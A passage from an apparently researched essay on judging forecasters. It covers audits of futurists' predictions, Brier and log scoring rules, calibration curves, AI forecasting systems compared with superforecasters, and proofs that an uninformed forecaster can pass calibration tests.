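Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Clarke was solid and Heinlein was bad, and judged that the three together had done about as well as a thoughtful person does at most things.

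Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up by leaving out near misses, which Luu would count as misses. Luu would also have thrown out some of the predictions that Arb counted as hits. These included a passage saying that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest", a string of questions about how computers might affect professional sport, and a prediction only that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Even after adjusting for near misses, Luu agrees that the three writers did significantly better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list. Among those futurists, Kaku had a success rate of 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon had one of 10%.

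Karnofsky and Luu are partly answering different questions, and both of their conclusions fit the figures in the table. Karnofsky asks whether long-range prediction is hopeless, because if it isn't, arguments about AI over the coming decades are worth considering. A hit rate of 30% to 45% on predictions that are often detailed and surprising is enough to show that it isn't hopeless. Luu asks whose predictions and methods to rely on, and someone who sounds sure but is wrong more often than right is a poor guide.

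Neither assessment has a proper baseline, as Karnofsky acknowledges, so they can't show how good the writers were. Arb's difficulty ratings are the nearest substitute, and they do separate Heinlein, who got one difficult prediction right out of 17, from the other two. But the raters were working in 2022, when it was hard to judge how strange a phone with a screen seemed in 1964.

The same problem affects *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn (Ehrlich's critic) and Anthony Wiener. The book listed a hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90% to 95%, and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees, but argues that being right on nearly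 half of such predictions still shows some foresight.

Translating words into probabilities has the largest effect here. If "very likely" meant 95%, Kahn and Wiener should have had about five misses in a hundred, but they had about 55. If it meant 60%, they were still overconfident, but much less so. A grader who can't ask the forecaster what a phrase meant should try a high and a low translation and report whether the verdict is the same under both, as it is here.

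Karnofsky expects today's AI forecasts to be better than the science-fiction writers' guesses, because today's forecasters spend far more time weighing evidence and state their uncertainty as probabilities. Luu replies that attaching a probability to a guess doesn't make it less of a guess. This disagreement can't be settled from the gradings of old futurists, because they hardly ever gave probabilities.

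### An audit of an AI sceptic

Luu's 2026 audit applies similar rules to Ed Zitron, a writer who runs a public relations firm and is one of the most widely cited critics of the AI industry. The audit began with a post on a Reddit forum for people who want faster AI progress. The post mocked Zitron's failed predictions, and Luu suspected that its writer might have picked the worst ones.

To get a less biased list, Luu asked ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu removed the predictions that ChatGPT had misread, those whose dates had not arrived, and those that could not be proven false. Luu also left out Zitron's false statements about the past and present, such as his claim in December 2024 that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year".

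One prediction shows how much these exclusions matter. The Reddit post said Zitron had forecast OpenAI's collapse within 12 to 24 months, and counted that as a miss. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised a lot more money. Read literally, the prediction was a hit. Luu excluded it as nearly a tautology, because OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue, and a company in that position must find money or fail. Luu's choice seems the most sensible of the three, and readers can check it because Luu explained it.

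Other predictions were clearer. Zitron called the target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of the year so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million. He wrote that the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, and it sold for $60 billion. In a November 2024 talk he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Luu concedes that Meta could still be dying slowly, but its growth contradicts Zitron's argument that the big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow.

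Zitron doesn't give probabilities, but Luu reads some of his strongest statements as claims of at least 99.9999% certainty, which would make a single miss damning. That estimate is extreme, because most people don't use insults to express such precise probabilities. If the same statements meant 90%, one miss in ten would be normal, and a grader would need to know how many of Zitron's equally confident predictions had come true. Zitron's repeated misses are stronger evidence against him than the wording of any one of them.

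Luu admits to doing the audit alone, after four hours of sleep, and thinks the post almost certainly contains errors, because reading many bad arguments in a row makes a grader careless. After publication, a reader pointed out that one prediction Luu had taken to be about OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably about an earlier model, GPT-4.5, and Luu corrected it. Luu is also plainly hostile to Zitron and has argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI could take over, so it would have helped to have another grader with different sympathies.

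The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) agrees with Luu's reading of Zitron's central prediction. It compares an article Zitron published in March 2024 with one from April 2026. In the first, Zitron argued that AI would have to become much better to be profitable, and he repeatedly predicted that it would not improve that much, a prediction that was plainly wrong by 2026.

Zitron's defenders told Luu that he had never made these predictions, or that he was early rather than wrong. The second defence resembles Kurzweil's "essentially correct", but it works less well for Zitron. A predicted technology can arrive late, but a prediction that models would stop improving in 2024 can't come true later, because they have already improved. The defence could still apply to his forecasts of a financial crash. In a Reddit comment written before the audit, Zitron said that his work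 was thorough and that he had thought through every point. His predictions have also become harder to grade. Luu quotes him saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and noticed that he made fewer dated predictions after that.

### Extraction and grading by language models

Grading is slow, which is one reason so few records exist. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether GPT-4o and o1, two language models that OpenAI released in 2024, could do part of the work. Spicer gave them an Asimov article that Arb had already graded and asked them to extract the predictions about technology and score them on Arb's scale.

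The first difficulty was getting a consistent list of predictions. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 in the same article, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable. The reasoning model o1 was more consistent, finding between 12 and 17. In a typical run, the models listed 15 predictions and Arb listed 14. Ten predictions appeared on both lists, and the models gave seven of those the same score as Arb's human graders did.

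Of the four predictions that the models missed, two concerned birth rates, and Spicer thinks the models ruled them out as unrelated to technology. The other two were that there would be a space station and that people would return to the Moon "in force". Spicer thinks the models merged these with similar predictions about space. So the models were making the same decisions about splitting and relevance that human graders disagree about, but they made them differently from run to run and did not report them.

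The agreement on scores is also weaker evidence than it looks. The models' first scores were generally harsher than Arb's, and Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring them closer, so the agreement on seven out of ten predictions partly reflects tuning to Arb's opinions. A fair test would use a second article not used in the tuning. Even without the tuning, Spicer's sample of one article and ten matched predictions would be too small to give a reliable error rate.

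Luu's experience with ChatGPT in 2026 suggests that newer models still make such errors, and that the errors can lean in one direction. When ChatGPT misread one of Zitron's posts, it generally attributed to him a wrong prediction that he hadn't made. A grader who trusted its list would have made Zitron's record look worse than it was. Luu also asked ChatGPT and Claude to check the finished audit. ChatGPT found every error that Claude found and several more, but it objected to jokes and to statements that were generally true.

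Language models that grade old predictions have usually read about the outcomes in training, so they can't choose which sentences count as predictions without knowing which ones came true. Human graders have the same problem, but they can ask a colleague who hasn't looked up the outcomes to choose the sentences.

These errors are manageable if someone runs the extraction several times, compares the lists, and checks every disputed item against the original text. But Spicer did not try to automate the slowest part of the job, which was finding and collecting what Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had written. That took Arb five of its eight person-weeks.

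## Scoring probabilities and checking calibration

A hit rate, such as the 86% that Kurzweil gave himself, can look good because the questions were easy, as with the psychics' safest predictions. It also ignores how sure the forecaster was. Suppose Ann and Ben each make ten predictions and get six right. Ann says she is 95% sure every time, and Ben says 60%. Their hit rates are the same, but Ben's confidence matches his results, while anyone relying on Ann would plan for one failure in twenty and see four in ten.

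### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score, which G. W. Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When one of Ann's 95% predictions comes true, the gap is 0.05 and the score is 0.0025. When one fails, the gap is 0.95 and the score is 0.9025. Her average over the ten predictions is (6 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.3625.

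The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0 and all others are negative, so higher is better. Ann gets −0.05 for each success and −3.00 for each failure.

| | Brier if right | Brier if wrong | Average Brier | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (95%) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 | −1.23 |
| Ben (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.67 |
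| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Ann did much worse than someone who said 50% every time, which is what a person with no idea should say. Ben did slightly better than that person.

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football prediction tournaments run by the mathematics department at York. After the department switched to log scores, some players gave 100% to one result near the end of a tournament, were wrong, and finished on minus infinity. MacKay compares them to gamblers who bet all their money on the wrong outcome and have to leave the game.

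This makes the log score better for judging forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose an event has a 1% chance. One person says 1%, and another says 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of a hundred. Their Brier scores will be almost the same on average, 0.0099 for the first and 0.0100 for the second, but their log scores will average about −0.056 and −0.092. But with the log score, one careless 0% or one typing error can ruin an otherwise excellent record.

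With three or more possible outcomes, the log and Brier scores can also rank forecasters differently. MacKay imagines a match that Brazil wins, for which one forecaster gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gets the better log score for having given more probability to what happened. The Brier score, which for several outcomes adds up the squared gaps and halves the total, is 0.19 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Lower is better, so the first forecaster wins, because the second put a large probability on a single wrong outcome. MacKay thinks it rather unfair to score people on things that didn't happen. The problem doesn't arise when there are only two outcomes. Some publications leave out the halving, which doubles every score, so readers should check that two Brier scores use the same scale before comparing them.

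### Why honesty gives the best expected score

A scoring formula is useful only if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules. A few lines of algebra prove that the Brier score is one.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states probability q. The forecaster expects the event to happen with probability p, which would cost (1 − q)², and not to happen with probability 1 − p, which would cost q². The expected score is therefore:

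p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last step adds and subtracts p². The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the event's uncertainty. The other part, (q − p)², is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the forecaster gets the best expected score by being honest. The formula also explains Ann's score. She said 95% about things that happened 60% of the time, so she scored 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.35² = 0.3625.

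This formula penalizes small errors only slightly. A forecaster who is off by ten points scores 0.01, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, so it takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart.

The log score is also proper. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q equals p.

Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the unsquared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a forecaster who believes the probability is p and states q expects a gap of p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so unless p is exactly 50%, the forecaster does best by stating 0% or 100%. Someone who believes 60%, for example, expects a gap of 0.48 by stating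 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

The same post shows how easily a scoring formula can lose this property. Its writers work with the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Tetlock. They wanted a number that was easier to understand than a squared error, so they proposed the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight gets 100, and always saying 50% gets 50. They wrote that the index was still proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader replied that on a single question the square root undoes the squaring, which leaves the plain gap again, and the institute accepted the correction. The mistake does little harm when someone calculates the index from an average over hundreds of questions, because one forecast can hardly change the average and the ranking is the same as under the Brier score.

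Prizes can cause the same trouble. MacKay points out that an employer who pays a weather forecaster by Brier score has to make the bonus proportional to the score. If the employer pays the bonus only to forecasters who pass a threshold, someone just short of it has a reason to gamble.

### Comparing scores from different questions

The algebra also shows why one person's score of 0.20 may reflect better forecasting than another's 0.10. If a forecaster states the true chance p exactly, the second part of the formula is zero and the expected score is p(1 − p).

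| True chance of the event | Best possible expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

Since p(1 − p) rises until p reaches 50% and then falls, a perfectly informed forecaster can expect a score no better than 0.21 on questions whose true chance is between 30% and 70%. A much worse forecaster can beat that on easier questions. Someone who says 25% for events with a 10% chance is off by 15 points every time, but will average 0.09 + 0.15², or about 0.11.

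Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, used this argument to defend its record on AI. Its crowd forecast had scored 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, and critics had called a similar result close to chance. Metaculus replied that even a perfect forecaster would score worse than 0.207 on questions with a true chance between 30% and 70%. Its researchers simulated the 64 questions many times, assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

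The reply shows that excellent forecasting could produce a score of 0.207, but not that it did. Metaculus compared the crowd with someone who always said 50%, which is an easy baseline to beat. Metaculus says about 70% of the questions on its main feed end in "no". Someone who knew only this and always said 30% would score 0.21 on such questions. If the AI questions had the same pattern, the crowd's 0.207 was barely better. A second Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, did clearly better, at 0.182.

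A skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by a baseline's score, so 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. MacKay concludes that there is still no fair way to compare scores across places or tournaments whose events happen with different frequencies. Where it rains on half of all days, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25, and where it rains on one day in ten, it scores 0.09. A forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points every day is penalized 0.01 in both places, but that is 4% of the first baseline score and 11% of the second.

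Many forecasting sites therefore use relative scores, which compare each person with others who answered the same question. These adjust for difficulty, but forecasters can still choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that choosing questions well can matter more than forecasting well. For example, someone who wants to protect an average Brier score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) should skip every question with a true chance between 20% and 80%, even when they know the chance exactly.

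Averaging relative scores only changes which questions people avoid. Suppose the crowd gives an event 5%, and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Saying 0% would beat the crowd by a few thousandths of a point at most, while Sempere and Lawsen noticed that good forecasters tend to beat it by 0.05 or more per question. A forecaster with that record would do better to skip the question, because even a perfectly accurate answer would lower their average.

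Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them creates the opposite problem, because people gain by answering every question, even ones they know nothing about. Suppose two forecasters say 90% and 50%, and a third copies their average, 70%. If the event happens, the first two score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, and the copier scores 0.09. If it doesn't, they average 0.53 and the copier scores 0.49. Either way, the copier beats their average score by 0.04. One of the paper's two authors, a top-fifty forecaster on Metaculus, thought that someone who copied the site's median on every question could reach its top hundred within a few months.

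Beating the crowd on a few questions can also be luck. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* describes its author beating the crowd on all of a dozen questions, often by saying about 20% when the crowd said 40%. None of the events happened. But if each really had an independent 20% chance, there was only about a 7% chance that none of them would happen.

The best protection against forecasters choosing favorable questions is to have everyone answer the same ones. Where that isn't possible, forecasters can commit to a list of questions in advance, or at least publish which ones they skipped.

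### Building a calibration curve

Checking a forecaster's calibration doesn't require comparing them to anyone else. The checker groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. Here is an invented record of 100 forecasts, in which 30 of the events happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
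| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

A calibration curve plots the first column along the bottom of a graph and the last column up the side. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. This forecaster's curve starts a little above the diagonal, crosses it at 30% and ends well below it, where events rated 90% happened 70% of the time. A curve flatter than the diagonal is the usual sign of overconfidence, and Tetlock's experts had the same figures at the top end.

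Each point is uncertain, however. If a forecaster says 80% about ten separate events, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often see seven or nine of the events happen instead of eight, and will see six or fewer about 12% of the time. Reducing the standard error to five percentage points takes 64 forecasts at 80%, and more if the events tend to happen together.

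If the forecaster in the invented record were well calibrated, there would be about a 7% chance that seven or fewer of the ten 90% forecasts came true, and about a 6% chance that eight or fewer of the twenty 60% forecasts did. Neither result is strong evidence alone, but both are off in the same direction, so overconfidence is the most likely explanation.

Metaculus handled this uncertainty by drawing a 50% confidence interval around each point on its AI curve. If the forecasts were calibrated, about half of those intervals should have crossed the diagonal, and about half did. The researchers claimed only that they couldn't show the crowd was badly calibrated. With 64 questions spread over the whole curve, moderate errors would have been hard to see.

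Wide groups can hide poor calibration. Suppose someone says 60% about ten events, four of which happen, and 80% about ten others, all of which happen. A checker who puts both sets in one group will find that the average forecast and the frequency are both 70%, and wrongly conclude that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Narrow groups avoid this but contain fewer forecasts, so the frequency in each one is less reliable.

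### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 A. H. Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of events that happened, across all the forecasts. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave to each group of events and the fraction of that group that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's fraction and f. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts.

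For the invented record, f is 30%, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The calibration error is:

(40 × 0.05² + 30 × 0² + 20 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.013

The discrimination is:

(40 × 0.15² + 30 × 0² + 20 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.4²) / 100 = 0.027

The Brier score is therefore 0.21 − 0.027 + 0.013 = 0.196. The forecaster beat the 0.21 they would have scored by always predicting the base rate, but overconfidence cancelled about half of the advantage.

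Someone who said 30% for all 100 events would be perfectly calibrated, because 30% of them happened. All the forecasts would fall into one group whose frequency equals f, so the calibration error and the discrimination would both be zero, and the score would be 0.21. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is just as well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A calibration curve on its own therefore can't show that a forecaster knows anything, and a forecaster can even pass the check on purpose.

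Listeners can correct a forecaster's bad calibration if it is consistent, but they can't add knowledge the forecaster doesn't have. Suppose someone says 40% for a set of events that never happen and 60% for a set that always do. Their Brier score is a mediocre 0.16, all of it calibration error. A listener who has seen the record can read "40%" as "no" and "60%" as "yes" and be right every time.

Murphy's split works best for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that it is hard to apply to tournaments that mix subjects. One reason is that its results depend on how the questions are worded. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of ten events and none of them happens. Uncertainty and discrimination are both zero, and the Brier score of 0.04 comes entirely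 from calibration error. Rewording five of the questions, so that "Will the government fall?" becomes "Will the government survive?", leaves the forecaster's beliefs unchanged, but the record now shows five events at 20% that didn't happen and five at 80% that did. The Brier score is still 0.04, but uncertainty and discrimination both rise to 0.25, which is the highest discrimination possible for this record.

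### Do AI systems match the best human forecasters?

Several companies now build AI forecasters, usually by giving a general language model software that makes it search the news, break a question into parts and combine several answers. In 2026 people began to argue about whether these systems had caught up with the best human forecasters. They disagree largely about which questions and which baseline make a fair comparison.

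*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, which the Forecasting Research Institute still runs. Every two weeks the institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. It generates half from data series, asking for instance whether an inflation measure will be higher in a year, and takes the other half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human comparison group is 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

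Since newer systems answer different questions, the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price. For data questions, it uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. This allows it to compare two forecasters who shared no questions through others who shared questions with both. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in October 2025 that the superforecasters led with 0.081, against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The two had no questions in common, so the comparison depended entirely on other AI models that linked them.

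The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had probably closed. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the overall score, a test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily have produced a gap as large as the one observed. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, but the institute said that its results fitted parity better than an AI lead. It also said that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

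Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Hatch, wrote that the human forecasts were two years old and on completely different questions from the ones the AI systems now get. He asked for a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the company's research shows that teams do better. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they also had to answer many questions in little time.

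The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its facts are right, and most of them are in the institute's own caveats. They show that the 2024 forecasts probably understate what a superforecaster team can do, but not by how much.

Good Judgment also complained that AI systems may just be copying the market. The institute shows many of them the market price in the question, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) therefore used the market price as the baseline. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse on market questions than they would have by repeating the price. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. The superforecasters had seen prices too, and some mentioned them in their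 reasoning.

Dominus's analysis partly addresses the complaint about different questions. When Dominus reweighted the market questions to match the mix the humans had faced, the superforecasters' lead over the market changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. But their published score on the Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The score fell because the index includes the average difficulty of all the questions, and newer questions had been harder, so comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters had got worse.

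Good Judgment's preferred evidence also has a scoring problem. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score was less than 0.01 better than that of someone who said 92%. If the Fed hadn't cut, their penalty under the log score would have been infinite. The company says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much better evidence than a single meeting.

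Metaculus comes closer to the contest Hatch asked for. Since 2024 it has given the same questions to ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and to AI systems that outside developers enter. In spring 2026 there were 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each one and could discuss it with each other. The AI systems answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best AI systems by their results on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions can't get a system onto the team. It compares the two teams' combined forecasts.

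The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts each average score into the probability the AI team typically gave an outcome when the Pros gave it 50%.

| Round | AI team's average score | Equivalent probability |
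|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The Pros were clearly ahead in three of the first four rounds, and in July 2026 Good Judgment cited their large lead as evidence for humans. That lead disappeared in the two latest rounds. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in September, reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.9 to 2.4 for the spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a near tie for the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. Individual Pros still do better than individual AI systems, but only four of the ten beat every system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

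Hatch's remaining objection, that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, is true. But Metaculus also selects its Pros for long records of accuracy, and they worked together on live questions, which Good Judgment said the 2024 superforecasters had not done. The Metaculus result is therefore better evidence of parity than ForecastBench is, at least for questions that settle within a few months.

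The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The evidence supports "equal", but the case for "beat" rests mainly on rankings such as the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about fifty questions a season. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that an AI system was leading the summer cup on August 20 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. With so few questions, luck can greatly affect the rankings, whether an AI or a human is leading. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that AI systems couldn't compete with the best humans, now works with one of the companies that build them.

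The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another one-off round would start to go out of date immediately. It said the contest should run continuously, with forecasters updating their answers and real decision-makers choosing the topics. Skill at longer-range forecasting will take longer to compare. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but most that have settled so far were short.

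## Whether an ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test

A forecaster who always states the base rate is well calibrated but has to know the base rate. Game theorists have proved that a forecaster who doesn't know even the base rate can pass a calibration test, whatever happens. They imagine a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob, who may know the true probabilities or nothing at all. Alice wants a test that Bob will pass only if he knows something. Bob knows how the test works and may be a strategic forecaster, who chooses forecasts to pass a test, win a prize or influence an audience rather than to report a belief.

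The statistician Philip Dawid defined the usual test in 1982, and *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes his definition. A forecaster passes if, over an endless series of rain forecasts, every point of the calibration curve lies on the diagonal. Dawid proved that someone who states the true probabilities will eventually pass, so Alice is unlikely to reject a real expert if she waits long enough.

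### How Bob can pass

Suppose Bob knows nothing about the weather, and an opponent, the rainmaker, controls it and wants to make him look bad. If Bob follows a fixed rule, the rainmaker can work out his next forecast and make it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. Every number Bob uses will then be at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days he uses it.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that Bob can win if he chooses his forecasts partly at random. The proof allows the rainmaker to know Bob's method and all his past forecasts, but not the result of today's draw. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, many journals rejected the paper outright because the result "cannot be true". The paper appeared seven years after its first version.

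*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a simple rule that Bob can follow. Suppose he forecasts only 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and each number stands for a range, so that 30% covers 20% to 40%. Before each forecast, he looks up how often it has rained after each number.

1. If the frequency for some number is inside its range, or he has never used that number, he states it.
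2. If every number is out of range, he finds two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. He picks one of the two at random.

Such a pair always exists in the second case. It can't rain too seldom after a 10% forecast, because that range starts at zero, and it can't rain too often after a 90% forecast. Somewhere in between, the errors must switch from too much rain to too little.

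Suppose it rained on 11 of the 20 days when Bob said 30%, and on 6 of the 30 days when he said 50%. The top of the 30% range is 8 days, so the first error is 3 days too many. The bottom of the 50% range is 12 days, so the second error is 6 days too few. Bob sets his odds in inverse proportion to the errors, saying 30% with probability two-thirds and 50% with probability one-third.

| Today's weather | If Bob says 30% | If Bob says 50% | Average change in total squared error |
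|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | First error rises from 3 to 3.6 | Second error falls from 6 to 5.4 | +0.36 |
| Dry | First error falls from 3 to 2.6 | Second error rises from 6 to 6.4 | +0.16 |

The total squared error was 9 + 36 = 45, and under this rule it grows by less than 1 a day on average, whatever the rainmaker does. After 10,000 days, Bob can therefore expect no number's error to be more than about 100 days, or 1% of all the days. To get closer than ten points to the true frequencies, he needs more numbers with narrower ranges.

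Bob chooses each forecast to offset errors in his past record, without learning anything about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart (2021) call this "backcasting" in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*.

Hart's proof shows why some method like this had to exist. If Bob knew the rainmaker's strategy, he could state the true chance of rain each day and be calibrated, so he has a good reply to every strategy. That doesn't normally mean a single reply works against all of them. But by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, one does in a finite game where both players can randomise.

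Hart also calculated that N³ forecasts are enough to guarantee Bob an expected gap of at most 1/N between his numbers and the frequencies. That means 1,000 forecasts for a gap of ten percentage points and 8,000 for a gap of five.

### Sandroni's theorem

Alice could look for patterns that a calibration test ignores. If the weather always goes dry, dry, wet, wet, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, even though it always rains after two dry days. Alice could add checks for this pattern and many others, but Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster could still pass.

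Let s be the sequence of outcomes over n days and f the sequence of forecasts. The test T(s, f) equals 1 if the forecaster passes and 0 if not. Let P be the true law of the weather, and let f_P(s) be the forecasts of someone who knows P and has seen the weather so far. The theorem says that if

P[T(s, f_P(s)) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε for every law P,

then Bob has a random method F, which requires no knowledge of P, such that

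Pr_F[T(s, f) = 1] ≥ 1 − ε for every sequence s.

For example, if ε is 5% and a true expert always has at least a 95% chance of passing, then an ignorant Bob does too, whatever the weather.

The theorem assumes that a true expert must be likely to pass. Without this, Alice could fail everybody. "Every law P" means that Alice rules out nothing about how the world works. Bob must also know the test and be able to randomise. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much because, as Foster and Vohra point out, a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. The test uses a finite number of outcomes and only the forecasts Bob actually made.

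The theorem is easiest to see with a test that lasts one day. If Alice wants true experts to pass at least 95% of the time, she can fail Bob only when something happens that he gave a chance of 5% or less, so he is safe if he says 50%. Saying 50% every day no longer works over ten days, because ten wet days in a row have a chance of only 1 in 1,024 under those forecasts, and Alice can fail him for that. The proof uses a minimax argument like Hart's to show that some other method works, but does not construct it.

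A proper scoring rule doesn't solve Alice's problem either, because she can't tell what score should count as a pass. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, because Bob can't push it to zero by hedging. He would get 0.25 by always saying 50%. That is the best possible score if each day's weather is a fair coin toss, but very bad if wet and dry days alternate, and Alice doesn't know which it is. Foster and Vohra conclude that scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters, but not for testing one against an unknown world.

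Silva (2020) argues in *An informational Ponzi-scheme* that these results are too pessimistic because they concern the worst case. In Silva's one-day test, Bob passes if he says 50% or more and it rains, or if he says less and it stays dry. A guesser passes half the time. So does a true expert when the chance of rain is exactly 50%, so in the worst case the test cannot tell them apart. But if every chance of rain is equally likely, a true expert passes three-quarters of the time. A tester who initially thought Bob was equally likely to be an expert or a guesser should therefore put the chance that he is a guesser at two-thirds after he fails. Real testers usually have some idea of how predictable their subject is, so they can learn more than the theorem suggests.

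### What Alice can change, and what it costs

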